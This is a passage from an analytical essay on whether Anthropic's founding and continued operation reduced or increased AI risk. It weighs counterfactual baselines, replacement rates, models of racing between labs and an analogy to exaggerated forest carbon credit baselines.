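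That fear comes from his account of the company's incentives. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly on the grounds that it distrusts whoever would lead instead. Thinking better of OpenAI would weaken that justification, so the company and its employees have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh says he didn't appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. If he is right, outsiders should give less weight to Anthropic's own estimates of what would happen without it. But the estimates could still be correct, since a competitor can be untrustworthy even when it is convenient to think so.

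### The case that Anthropic made things better

Zarkesh credits Anthropic, his former employer, with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and raising awareness of AI's risks. He also credits it with more recently letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next frontier training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, without waiting for competitors to do the same. Even if these benefits outweigh the harms, they support the case for Anthropic only if the world would have lacked them without the company.

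The early case for the company said so explicitly. *Core views on AI safety* was not yet public when someone considering a job in Anthropic's operations team interviewed its staff and wrote *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*. On this account, Anthropic could bring powerful AI forward by months or even years and still do good, provided that it brought forward a way of making such AI safe by more. Suppose dangerous AI arrives at time T and a reliable way to make it safe arrives later, at time S. If Anthropic makes the first arrive a years earlier and the second s years earlier, then

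unprotected time with Anthropic = (S − T) − (s − a)

and the company shortens the dangerous period if s is larger than a. With invented dates, suppose that without Anthropic the danger would arrive in 2032 and the solution in 2035. Anthropic moves them to 2031 and 2033, so the world spends two years unprotected instead of three. That is an improvement, though not much of one if a single unprotected year is enough for a catastrophe.

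The strategy therefore relied on the company carefully tracking what it would "counterfactually accelerate", and on giving up profits, talented recruits or investors' goodwill when the harms outweighed the benefits. Staff thought Anthropic would do this because its leaders cared about safety, few people had left, and employees could raise doubts. The post's writer added in a comment that the company would probably change course if someone made a good enough argument, but that nobody had yet tested this. Later evidence is mixed. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the reasons had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind, and the company has dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but it did delay that training run.

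*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* also reports two reasons to think that *a* would be small. One is that OpenAI already intended to move as fast as it could, so another competitor would not motivate it further. This was easier to believe when Anthropic was small. The other is that Anthropic would draw investors and customers away from OpenAI. It has attracted plenty of both, and OpenAI might well be richer without it. But, as the post acknowledges, Anthropic's success may also have convinced other investors that frontier AI was worth funding.

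As for s, Anthropic described its approach in *Core views* as "show, don't tell", meaning a steady stream of safety research with broad value for the AI community. Such research helps even if Anthropic's own models aren't the ones that matter, but only if other labs use it. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on *Core views*, Matuschak asked why other labs would pay any attention and complained that the document doesn't discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect them.

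In his November essay, Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is believable because frontier labs compete hard for researchers. But Amodei calls the practice "X" rather than naming one, so outsiders can't check his claim against what any competitor did.

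Safety frameworks are a likely example of Anthropic's influence on other labs. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar document that December. Anthropic's example may well have helped, but METR had also promoted the idea and might have persuaded OpenAI on its own. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still believes the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That opinion carries some weight because it comes from a critic, but nobody in this dispute has offered a measurement to support it.

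The company's policy work raises the same difficulty. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei said that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, California's transparency law for large AI developers, when supporting regulation was politically risky. He said that the company had argued for a stronger version and that many other parties had shaped the bill. Anthropic's support is well documented, but nobody knows whether the bill would have passed without it.

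### Tallinn's investment

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives much of his money to AI safety, was one of Anthropic's first investors. Critics often ask him why someone who worries about AI invests in it. He replied online that Anthropic could certainly have raised the same amount at least as easily without investors like him, and might have got a better valuation. He thinks that in most alternative histories venture capitalists fund the company from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He concedes that investors known to care about safety may have helped with early recruiting.

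If Tallinn is right, the venture capitalists were like the second assassin in the earlier example, ready to act if he didn't. Anthropic would still have existed if he had refused to invest, but with shareholders more interested in profit. This is a reasonable defence of his investment but not of Anthropic. The company exists in both of the worlds he compares, so his remark could be true whether Anthropic has made the world much safer or much more dangerous.

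If money was so easy to find, removing the safety-minded investors is not enough to create a no-lab baseline for 2021. The baseline has to assume that the founders decided not to start Anthropic, which again raises the question of what they would have done instead.

### Whether fewer labs would be easier to stop

Most of the arguments so far concern what Anthropic has already done, but Martin Randall and other commenters have also debated online whether having fewer labs would make the race easier to stop. The argument in favor is that every leading company has to drop out or agree to stop for the race to end, and without Anthropic there would be one fewer to deal with. Even if the others kept going, a company with one rival instead of two would be more likely to win, with its chance rising from a third to a half if all were equally matched, so it would get more of the benefit of its own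 spending on safety.

Suppose three labs each have an independent 50% chance of agreeing to stop, and the race ends only if all of them agree. The chance that it ends is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. With two labs, it is 25%. These numbers are invented, but removing a lab that might refuse always raises the chance if the other labs' chances of agreeing stay the same.

The remaining labs may not stay the same without Anthropic, since they would inherit some of its staff, customers and money. One commenter objected that a single huge company isn't necessarily easier to stop than two half its size. Still, to cancel the advantage of having one fewer lab, the chance that each agrees would have to fall considerably, from 50% to about 35% in the example.

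The advantage is much smaller if the missing lab was the one most willing to stop. Amodei has called publicly for the industry to slow down, so suppose Anthropic's chance of agreeing is 90%, while OpenAI's and Google's remain at 50%. The race then ends with a probability of 22.5% with Anthropic and 25% without it. The advantage disappears if Anthropic's arguments for slowing down make the other two even slightly more willing to stop. If their chances fall from 50% to 47% without Anthropic, the probability of stopping the race drops to about 22%. Altman's favourable response to Amodei's essay is weak evidence that Anthropic has this kind of influence.

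So the argument is strongest against a lab that would refuse to stop, and Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic would refuse. The calculation also leaves out other developers. If a Chinese developer won't agree to stop, the chance of stopping the race is zero, with or without Anthropic, until governments change that developer's mind.

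## A profit-driven firm in the lab's place

When critics accuse Anthropic of speeding up the race, its defenders often reply that somebody else would have been racing anyway. One forum commenter, who was unsure whether the company had done more good than harm, objected that "nothing" is not the counterfactual of Anthropic not existing. The commenter pictured a frontier with only OpenAI and Google DeepMind on it, and questioned whether that world would have had as much safety testing, as much cooperation with the British government's AI Security Institute or as much money for safety work. Set out in steps, the replacement argument runs as follows:

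- If the lab did not hold its place at the frontier, others would fill it.
- Whoever filled it would take less care over safety.
- Therefore the lab makes the world safer by holding the place.

Both premises can be partly true, since others might fill only half of the lab's place and be only slightly less careful. The commenter was also thinking of existing rivals growing larger. Those rivals already employ safety researchers, so Anthropic compares less favorably with them than with a firm that employs none.

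### How much of the place others would fill

The replacement rate, r, is the share of a lab's place that others would fill if it were absent, from 0 to 1. In the earlier example with invented numbers, expected harm was 20 with the lab and 24 with a profit-driven firm in its place. The figure of 18 for a world without the lab allowed for rivals filling part of the gap. To make r do that work instead, let 18 now stand for the harm if the place stayed empty. Expected harm without the lab is then

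(1 − r) × 18 + r × 24 = 18 + 6r

and the lab's effect is

(18 + 6r) − 20 = 6r − 2

The lab breaks even if others would fill a third of its place (r = 1/3), and it reduces harm at any higher r. If others would fill half, harm without the lab is 21 units, so the lab avoids 1 unit. If they would fill only a fifth, harm without it is 19.2, so the lab adds 0.8. A defender can claim the full +4 only if r = 1.

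The formula assumes that harm rises linearly as other firms fill the lab's place, which may be wrong. If a race becomes dangerous only once a third company has nearly caught up, half filling that place might do almost no damage. A firm that would have filled the whole place three years late also counts for less than 1 because of the delay.

Nobody has measured r for Anthropic, but there is some evidence about the people, money and customers that a replacement would need. In 2021 people were probably the scarcest of these. Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3, and few others had done anything similar. By 2026 far more people knew how to train a frontier model, and a new firm could try to hire them from the existing labs. Filling the vacancies at those labs would create vacancies elsewhere, and so on down a chain. Todd (2012) called this the Iteration Effect in *Which ethical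 careers make a difference?*, a thesis on career choice. The value of r depends on where the chain ends. The AI field stays the same size if someone from outside it fills the last vacancy, such as a physics graduate who would otherwise have gone into finance, but shrinks if nobody does.

Money seems easier to replace, since Tallinn thought venture capitalists would gladly have funded Anthropic without him, though he was talking about their enthusiasm for one exceptional team. Inflection, an AI company Mustafa Suleyman co-founded in 2022, raised more than a billion dollars and still lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Investors with no promising new company to back could have invested more in OpenAI, which would have filled part of Anthropic's place without adding a competitor.

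People who debate r often ask whether firms such as xAI and Inflection would have started without Anthropic. If they would have, they exist in both worlds, and they fill Anthropic's place only to the extent that they would have grown bigger without it. If they started, or grew so fast, because Anthropic had intensified the race, removing Anthropic also removes some of the competition they provide, and r falls. Both answers help the replacement argument less than its defenders might expect, although the sums that investors put into both firms show that plenty of money was available for AI companies.

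Customers are the easiest to replace if models are interchangeable. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), the business analyst Ben Thompson described a market in which the labs lose billions building leading models, open-source developers (mostly in China) distill them, and the free versions become good enough. Another seller would soon pick up Anthropic's customers in that market. But Thompson also found that Anthropic's newly released Fable made competing models feel "small and dumb", so its users would have lost something by switching. That same month, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone. Records of where those customers took their work would give a rough measure of r, although Anthropic's other models remained on sale.

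The value of r is probably higher for a closure in 2026 than for the founding in 2021, because there are now more trained people and more labs to absorb them. Whether it was above a third in 2021 depends heavily on whether the founders would otherwise have continued frontier work at OpenAI.

### Taking the job before someone worse does

Suppose r is 1, so that a more careless firm would certainly take the lab's place. Philosophers have disagreed for half a century about whether this would justify the lab in keeping its place. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Against Utilitarianism*. George is a chemist whose wife has to work to support the family, which strains them and their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without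 such scruples, who is likely to push the research "with greater zeal".

A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, describes two objections Williams made to this reasoning. The first is that it makes George responsible for what the other man would do. The second is that George cannot keep his integrity if he must set aside his deepest convictions whenever doing so would increase overall welfare.

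The obvious objection to Williams is that George's integrity does nothing for the people the weapons kill. If his rival's zeal would lead to a thousand deaths, George needs a very good reason for letting the man have the job. Williams's argument still has some force for an engineer with strong convictions who is considering a job at a frontier lab, but less for a company, which has a stated purpose and no inner life to protect. Another important difference is that George would fill an existing vacancy, whereas Anthropic's founders created a new place at the frontier and then had to argue that someone worse would otherwise have created it.

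Jonathan Glover took the excuse more seriously in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He also considered a scientist who takes a job in weapons research because someone else would do it anyway. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, Glover doubted that it helps to ask the scientist what would happen if everyone behaved like that. A full description of the act is "accepting a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise accept", and if everyone did that, the result would be no different.

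Glover looked for side effects instead. If the scientist refused the job, he could spend his time on more useful research. His refusal might also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and it would let him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job planning to work as slowly as he could get away with, he would have to deceive people constantly, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. Small acts can also start spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

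Glover admitted that these effects may be too weak to matter if the scientist is obscure, has a large family and can find no other work. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would be different. Anthropic's founders were closer to Russell's position, at least within their field. If they had publicly refused to build frontier models, some colleagues might have followed. They founded a lab instead, which showed other worried researchers that they could build the technology too. These effects belong in the lab's record even if we assume that r = 1.

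Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) describes an awkward consequence of Glover's position. If people came to believe that harmful acts are acceptable whenever they make no difference, they would excuse terrible behaviour with bad arguments, so it might be better if only a few people knew the principle. A safety-motivated lab can hardly keep its version secret, because it uses the argument to recruit. Each new lab can point to the previous ones as the worse alternative, as OpenAI's founders did with Google.

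William MacAskill applied similar reasoning to careers in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014), where he compared working for a charity with earning a high salary and giving much of it away. If someone nearly as good would have taken the charity job, the applicant adds only the difference between the two of them. But whoever would otherwise have taken the well-paid job would probably have kept the money. MacAskill also defended earning the money in a morally controversial career against two objections, one about harm and the other about integrity.

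This strengthens one part of the case for Anthropic. The commenter who rejected "nothing" as the counterfactual expected AI safety to receive hundreds of billions of dollars in funding. If much of that comes from Anthropic's shareholders and employees, the owners of a profit-driven firm would mostly have spent the same money on other things, even if the firm had built the same models. But a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog warns that when donors add up gains and harms this way, they can take full credit for the good they do while sharing the blame for the harm with everyone else in their industry. The post cites a Wall Street veteran who believed that the people in mortgage securitization could not have undone their collective harm even if they had all donated everything they ever earned. A donor at a frontier lab could make the same mistake by counting every dollar given and dismissing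 the harm as something others would have done.

### Safety that pays for itself

Profit alone can give a firm reason to spend money on safety. Customers dislike models that leak their data, courts award damages, and governments can take a product off the market. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and two months later it released Fable, a version with guardrails. According to Thompson, someone apparently found a way around the guardrails soon afterwards, and the government's order followed. Any firm would have lost sales because of the order, so a profit-driven firm that foresaw it would have had good reason to build stronger guardrails.

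Thompson thinks Anthropic feels free to pursue its business interests aggressively because it believes in its own commitment to safety. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted him on Anthropic's decision to cut off would-be competitors. Thompson saw a hard-nosed but understandable business decision, while the company's employees and supporters saw a regrettable but understandable safety decision. Both views could be right, but if the decision was good for business, a profit-driven firm would probably have made it too, and defenders cannot count it as a benefit that depended on Anthropic.

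The choice of which firm to imagine in the lab's place therefore matters a great deal. Amodei has compared Anthropic with a purely profit-maximizing company, but even that company would spend some money on safety. The table uses invented figures. It keeps the harm at 20 with the lab and 18 with no firm in its place, and changes only the replacement firm.

| Firm in the lab's place | Expected harm if it fills the whole place | The lab's effect at r = 1 | Break-even r |
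|---|---|---|---|
| Buys no safety at all | 30 | +10 | 1/6 |
| Buys safety when it pays | 24 | +4 | 1/3 |
| Buys safety when it pays, and it pays well | 21 | +1 | 2/3 |

A defender who assumes the firm would do nothing for safety makes the lab look ten times as valuable as it would be if safety paid well. This assumption also lowers the break-even rate from two thirds to one sixth, so the lab appears to do good even if others would have done very little of its work in its absence.

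Market incentives for safety are limited, though. A court cannot take more from a firm than the firm owns, so an accident that kills a million people may cost the owners no more than one just large enough to bankrupt the firm. A customer who pays extra for a model less likely to cause a catastrophe bears the whole extra cost but gets only a tiny share of the protection. A profit-driven firm would therefore probably do fairly well at preventing everyday failures and badly at preventing rare disasters. If Anthropic is much safer than its replacement would be, the difference should show up in precautions against disasters and in research it gives away to competitors.

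### What happened when forest projects chose their own baselines

A lab defending its existence gets to describe the firm that would replace it, and the more reckless the imagined firm, the better the lab looks. Developers of forest conservation projects had a similar freedom, and researchers have measured the results. Under REDD+, a scheme for protecting tropical forests, developers sell carbon credits, each representing a tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. A developer forecasts how much forest would be lost without the project, and the project earns credits for the difference between the forecast and the actual loss.

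Suppose a developer forecasts a loss of 1,000 hectares of forest and only 200 disappear, so the project earns credits for 800. If only 250 hectares would have disappeared without the project, it saved 50, or about 6% of what it claimed. As the environmental scientist Thales West told Eos, a more "catastrophic" baseline produces more credits, so developers have an incentive to exaggerate.

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) tested the baselines at 26 project sites in six countries. For each site, they constructed a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas chosen to match the site's characteristics and deforestation history. They then compared deforestation at the site after the project began with the losses observed in its control, instead of with the developer's forecast. Only eight of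 the 26 sites showed any evidence of reduced deforestation in the final results, published in *Science*, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Eighteen projects had enough public data to estimate credits, and their developers had expected up to 89 million by 2020. The forestry research centre CIFOR reported that only 5.4 million of these, or 6.1%, probably represented real reductions.

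West and colleagues did not attribute all of this to greed. Some developers may have extrapolated in good faith from alarming trends, and the rules usually fixed a baseline for ten years even if conditions changed. Others may have inflated their forecasts to sell more credits.

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for the *Science* paper to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group at Verra, which certifies the credits. They argued that the satellite data missed a lot of deforestation and that many of the controls were poor matches. For one project in dense Congolese rainforest, three of the four comparison areas were mostly savanna. They also found calculation errors, but correcting these raised the share of real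 credits only from 6.1% to 9.8%. Verra (2023) objected that the *Science* paper covered just 24 of its 93 registered projects, and pointed out in a separate critique that synthetic controls also rely on untestable assumptions.

Two later studies tested several of these objections. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, including West, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. It found that 36 of them had reduced deforestation, but that together the projects had claimed 10.7 times the reduction that independent estimates supported. Satellite data did not explain the gap, since a widely used public dataset detected at least as much deforestation inside the projects as the developers' own maps did. More likely causes were the forecasting models and the developers' comparison areas, which were easier to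 reach and less forested than the projects.

The critics could still say that outside researchers overlook local threats, such as disputes over land. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong an overlooked factor would have to be to close the gap. The strongest factor they had measured was how easily people could reach the forest, and even a hidden factor three times as strong would have left six of the 23 projects with smaller effects than they had claimed. They estimated that the projects had claimed 3.9 times too much overall. The exaggeration is therefore fairly well established, though its size is uncertain.

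Julia Jones, who worked on both of the 2026 studies, said in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". Likewise, a lab can do real good and exaggerate it, while its critics can understate that good by assuming that nobody else would have taken the lab's place.

Forest researchers could observe thousands of unprotected areas, but nobody can observe what the AI frontier would look like without Anthropic. One reform those researchers describe would still be useful. Under newer rules for forest credits, developers no longer choose their own comparison areas, and data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits do the analysis. Similarly, before an AI lab announces a decision, outsiders could write down what a profit-driven firm would do in its position, then compare that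 prediction with the decision.

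## How a growing number of frontier labs changes the comparison

Anthropic's place was probably easier to fill in 2026 than in 2021, partly because more companies were trying to fill it. The growing number of frontier labs also changes the no-lab baseline more directly, because removing one lab may delay a dangerous capability by a year if two are racing towards it, but by only ten days if nine are.

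### How many labs there have been

Nobody keeps an official list of frontier labs. The research group Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* says it has no formal criteria for inclusion and gives priority to companies that are near the frontier or commercially important. Any count therefore depends on how close to the frontier a lab must be to qualify.

In 2015 there were no general-purpose models to rank, so the frontier labs were those with the people, money and ambition to build human-level AI. DeepMind, which Google owned, had all three. Facebook and Baidu also ran large AI labs, but building human-level AI was not their main business. By a strict count, Google was the only frontier company until December, when OpenAI was founded in response to it. In 2021, a strict count would include only OpenAI and Google. Anthropic was founded that year but did not train the first version of Claude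 until the following spring. A looser count would be higher, because Microsoft and Nvidia jointly trained a language model larger than GPT-3.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by the end of that year Anthropic and Google had competing chatbots on the market. Meta was well behind. On an average of four benchmarks by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, its Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then OpenAI's second-best model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in the three years to April 2026. This count includes makers of cheap models that are some way behind the best.

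Other counts for 2026 vary just as much. The newsletter Interconnects, looking back on 2025, counted four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading companies. It includes three from China and one from France but leaves out the smaller American competitors of xAI and Meta. No company has stayed ahead for long. According to the data site Globaia, the record on Epoch AI's capabilities index has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4, or about once every four months.

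Developers of open-weight models are close behind the closed labs. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open models on 3 December and looked up when a public closed model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The lag has not shrunk steadily, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. The lag also depends on the skill, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found it was about twice as long for hacking and related work. Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

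Moonshot and Amazon have recently come close to the frontier, but several start-ups with famous founders have not. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found in October 2026 that the best models from Thinking Machines Lab scored 25 and 26 on an index where the top five scored between 54 and 58. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, had not released a model. Neither had Ineffable Intelligence, although DeepMind's former head of reinforcement learning had raised $1.1 billion for it that April.

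### How much one lab brings forward the first arrival

Suppose that n equally good labs are each trying to reach some dangerous capability, and that each would take 24 months on average. Their times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, which means that a lab's chance of succeeding in the next month is always the same, however long it has been trying. With n labs trying at once, success somewhere is n times as frequent, so the average wait for the first one is 24/n months. Without one of the labs, it is 24/(n − 1). Removing a lab therefore delays the first arrival by

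24/(n − 1) − 24/n = 24/(n(n − 1)) months

| Labs | Average wait with all of them | Average wait with one fewer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 6 | 4 months | 4.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 9 | 2.7 months | 3 months | 0.33 months |

The 24-month average is invented, but with any average, going from three labs to nine cuts one lab's effect on the date to a twelfth of what it was.

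These delays are averages over very different cases. Removing one of six labs makes no difference five times out of six, because another lab would have been first anyway. In the remaining cases, it delays the breakthrough by an average of 4.8 months. So a lab's defenders will usually be right that a particular breakthrough would have happened on the same day without the lab, but the lab may still have made breakthroughs come sooner on average.

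### Unequal labs, copying and new entrants

Real labs are not equally productive. If one of six labs is as productive as three of the others combined, the six together are as productive as eight ordinary labs. Removing that lab lengthens the wait from 3 months to 4.8, a delay of 1.8 months, compared with 0.8 if all six were equal. If it is only half as productive as each of the others, the delay is about 0.4 months. Simply counting labs therefore understates the effect of a company at the top of the rankings, as Anthropic was in December 2026.

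Labs also learn from one another. Suppose the other five would each work 10% more slowly without the missing lab's published methods, its former employees and its models to distill. The first arrival then takes 5.3 months, and the delay grows from 0.8 months to 1.3. Moonshot could learn from the closed labs' products when it achieved its 93-day lag, so that figure doesn't estimate how long the world would have waited without those labs.

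A single lab sometimes matters less when labs learn from one another. If they all use the same methods and are waiting for the same new chips, they will reach a given capability within weeks of each other, and removing any one of them will hardly change when that capability first appears.

New entrants can matter more than either. Suppose that one of the six labs drew in two of the others, by showing investors that the business could make money or by training the people who left to start them. Without that lab there would be only three, and the first arrival would take 8 months instead of 4. This 4-month delay is five times as long as the delay from removing a lab that attracted nobody, which would leave five. Anthropic's critics make this sort of argument when they say that the company helped xAI raise money. The argument is stronger for OpenAI, since Anthropic's founders came from there.

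Induced entry matters only to the extent that the entrants succeed. A start-up that has a billion dollars but no model near the frontier adds little to the chance that some lab advances the frontier next month, though it may hire people who would have been more productive elsewhere. Removing a lab can also invite entry if investors see an opening. A newcomer of equal strength would fully replace the removed lab, making the replacement rate 1 and the delay zero.

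### Whether more labs make the race more dangerous

An earlier arrival is worse only if it leaves less time for safety work, but the number of labs may also affect how careful each lab is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this second effect. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety builds AI first, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity towards each other, e, ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

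Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely by d if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en)

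unless μ is at least en, in which case every team chooses complete safety. With μ and e both set to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 83% for six.

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in which extra teams make the race safer. This happens when each team knows its own skill but not the others', and skill matters far more than cutting corners. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, their formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only unskilled teams take risks in this version, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%. They thought the exception too narrow to act on and recommended encouraging teams to merge.

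A later model, in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reverses the main result. Polborn assumes that the most reckless competitor alone determines the risk of catastrophe. The others then match its recklessness, because being safer would lower their chance of winning without lowering the risk. The risk is lowest with one developer and highest with two. Beyond two, each competitor gains less from a little extra recklessness, because it is less likely to decide who wins. But this result depends on how much the most reckless competitor values winning. If it values winning twice as much as avoiding catastrophe, Polborn's formula implies more pressure to be reckless with three competitors than with two.

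The following year, Polborn and two colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in the model divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. The more firms share the pool, the more of it goes to speed, and the greater the risk. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

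Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the chance of catastrophe in a similar race at 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the differences between these figures are results of the model. As with the delays in the table above, going from three labs to two helps a great deal and going from five to four does not help at all. With four labs, each already puts 95% of its computing power into making models more capable, which is the most Gan's model allows. Gan also tried a version in which every lab adds a fixed hazard of its own. With more labs, each may then race less hard, but the total risk still rose with every lab added, up to the five Gan tested.

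Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a missing lab's resources pass to the remaining firms, while Gan assumes that they vanish. Extra labs add risk under both of these nearly opposite assumptions, so that result does not seem to depend on how much of a lab's place others would fill. However, the result is about typical labs. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same preferences, and Gan gives every lab the same fixed share of safety work, so neither model can show what happens when the extra lab is unusually careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest to addressing that case, finding that a cautious publicly funded entrant can help in some circumstances.

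### What a careful lab's example is worth in a crowd

Growth in the number of frontier labs reduces the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race, but it may also reduce the good the company does by being careful.

The effect of adding labs depends on whose carelessness matters. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's does. One careful lab among three equals wins a third of the time, and one among nine wins a ninth of the time. Going from three labs to nine therefore cuts the value of its care to a third, but cuts its effect on the arrival date to a twelfth, so a careful lab looks better when there are more labs. Polborn assumes instead that the most reckless lab determines the risk. The careful lab's precautions then achieve nothing unless all the others copy them. If each of the others has an 80% chance of copying, independently of the rest, all of them do so 64% of the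 time when there are two others and only 17% of the time when there are eight.

The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that good examples have not spread very far. In July 2026 Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, and the other six companies got between D+ and F. Five of the nine, including Meta and xAI, had published safety frameworks. The reviewers told the other four (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish a full one. Anthropic's example could have led at most four of its eight competitors to publish frameworks, and approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe may have been part of the reason they did.

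Labs might copy a competitor's slowdown more readily than a document. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds a modest effect of this kind in a race between three labs. If one lab almost stops its capabilities research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. With only two labs the risk is 53%, so on these figures the risk is about the same whether the third lab stays open but stops racing or never existed.

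People sometimes take more risks when they are overtaken. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that volunteers playing a race game were more likely to choose unsafe development if they were behind. In a race among nine labs, eight are behind. Their haste matters little while they are years from building anything dangerous, but some of them are now only months away.

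### Judging a founding and judging a closure

Founders should be judged by what they could have known at the time. OpenAI's founders could have read *Racing to the Precipice*, which was two years old when they began and gave a reason not to add a team. They could have replied that it assumed identical teams, whereas they meant to be more careful than Google. They could also have worked out that adding a second lab brings forward the date of the first success more than adding any later lab does, but they could not have known that ChatGPT would bring in so many other labs.

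Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and their departure weakened it. If the two companies together were at first only as productive as OpenAI had been, founding Anthropic did not speed up AI development in 2021. But it did add a third competitor, which is a danger in itself under the 2013 model. Any effect on speed came later, as both companies grew.

The founders also had to guess how many labs there would be by the time it mattered. If they thought three and nine were equally likely, the formula gives a delay of 4 months for three labs and a third of a month for nine, an average of nearly 2.2 months. For six labs, the average number, it gives only 0.8 months. Founders who plan for the average number of labs will underestimate their effect, because a lab matters much more in a small field.

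It would be wrong to excuse Anthropic's founding by pointing to the number of frontier labs in 2026, because any labs that Anthropic helped attract are part of its effect. If a field of six labs included Anthropic and two others it had drawn in, there would have been only three labs without it, so Anthropic could not claim that it brought the first arrival forward by only 0.8 months.

A board considering closure in December 2026 can leave that out, because any competitors that Anthropic drew in already exist and will stay. The 4-month figure therefore applies only to the founding. Among nine equal labs, closing one delays the next dangerous capability by about ten days, or about 25 days if Anthropic is as productive as three of the others. Even that delay could disappear if its employees started new companies, as people leaving the big labs have often done. If they started two labs as good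 as the old one, there would be ten in all, and the first to reach the capability would do so about eight days sooner than if Anthropic had stayed open.

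## Why rival firms are poor evidence of what would have happened

People usually judge how a less safety-minded company would behave in Anthropic's place by looking at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These firms are contaminated comparators, meaning that their own conduct has changed because of the lab being judged. Since 2021, Anthropic has hired from its rivals, competed for their customers and published policies they could copy. So if Anthropic tests its models more thoroughly than they do, the difference is not a reliable measure of how much its motives matter.

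### The no-interference assumption

A comparison group shows what would have happened without a treatment only if the treatment doesn't affect that group. Suppose half the children in a school get a measles vaccine. The other half will also catch less measles, because fewer classmates can infect them, so comparing the two halves understates the vaccine's effect. Statisticians call the requirement "no interference." *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) credits Cox with first formalizing it in 1958. Rubin later made it part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which also rules out hidden versions of the treatment.

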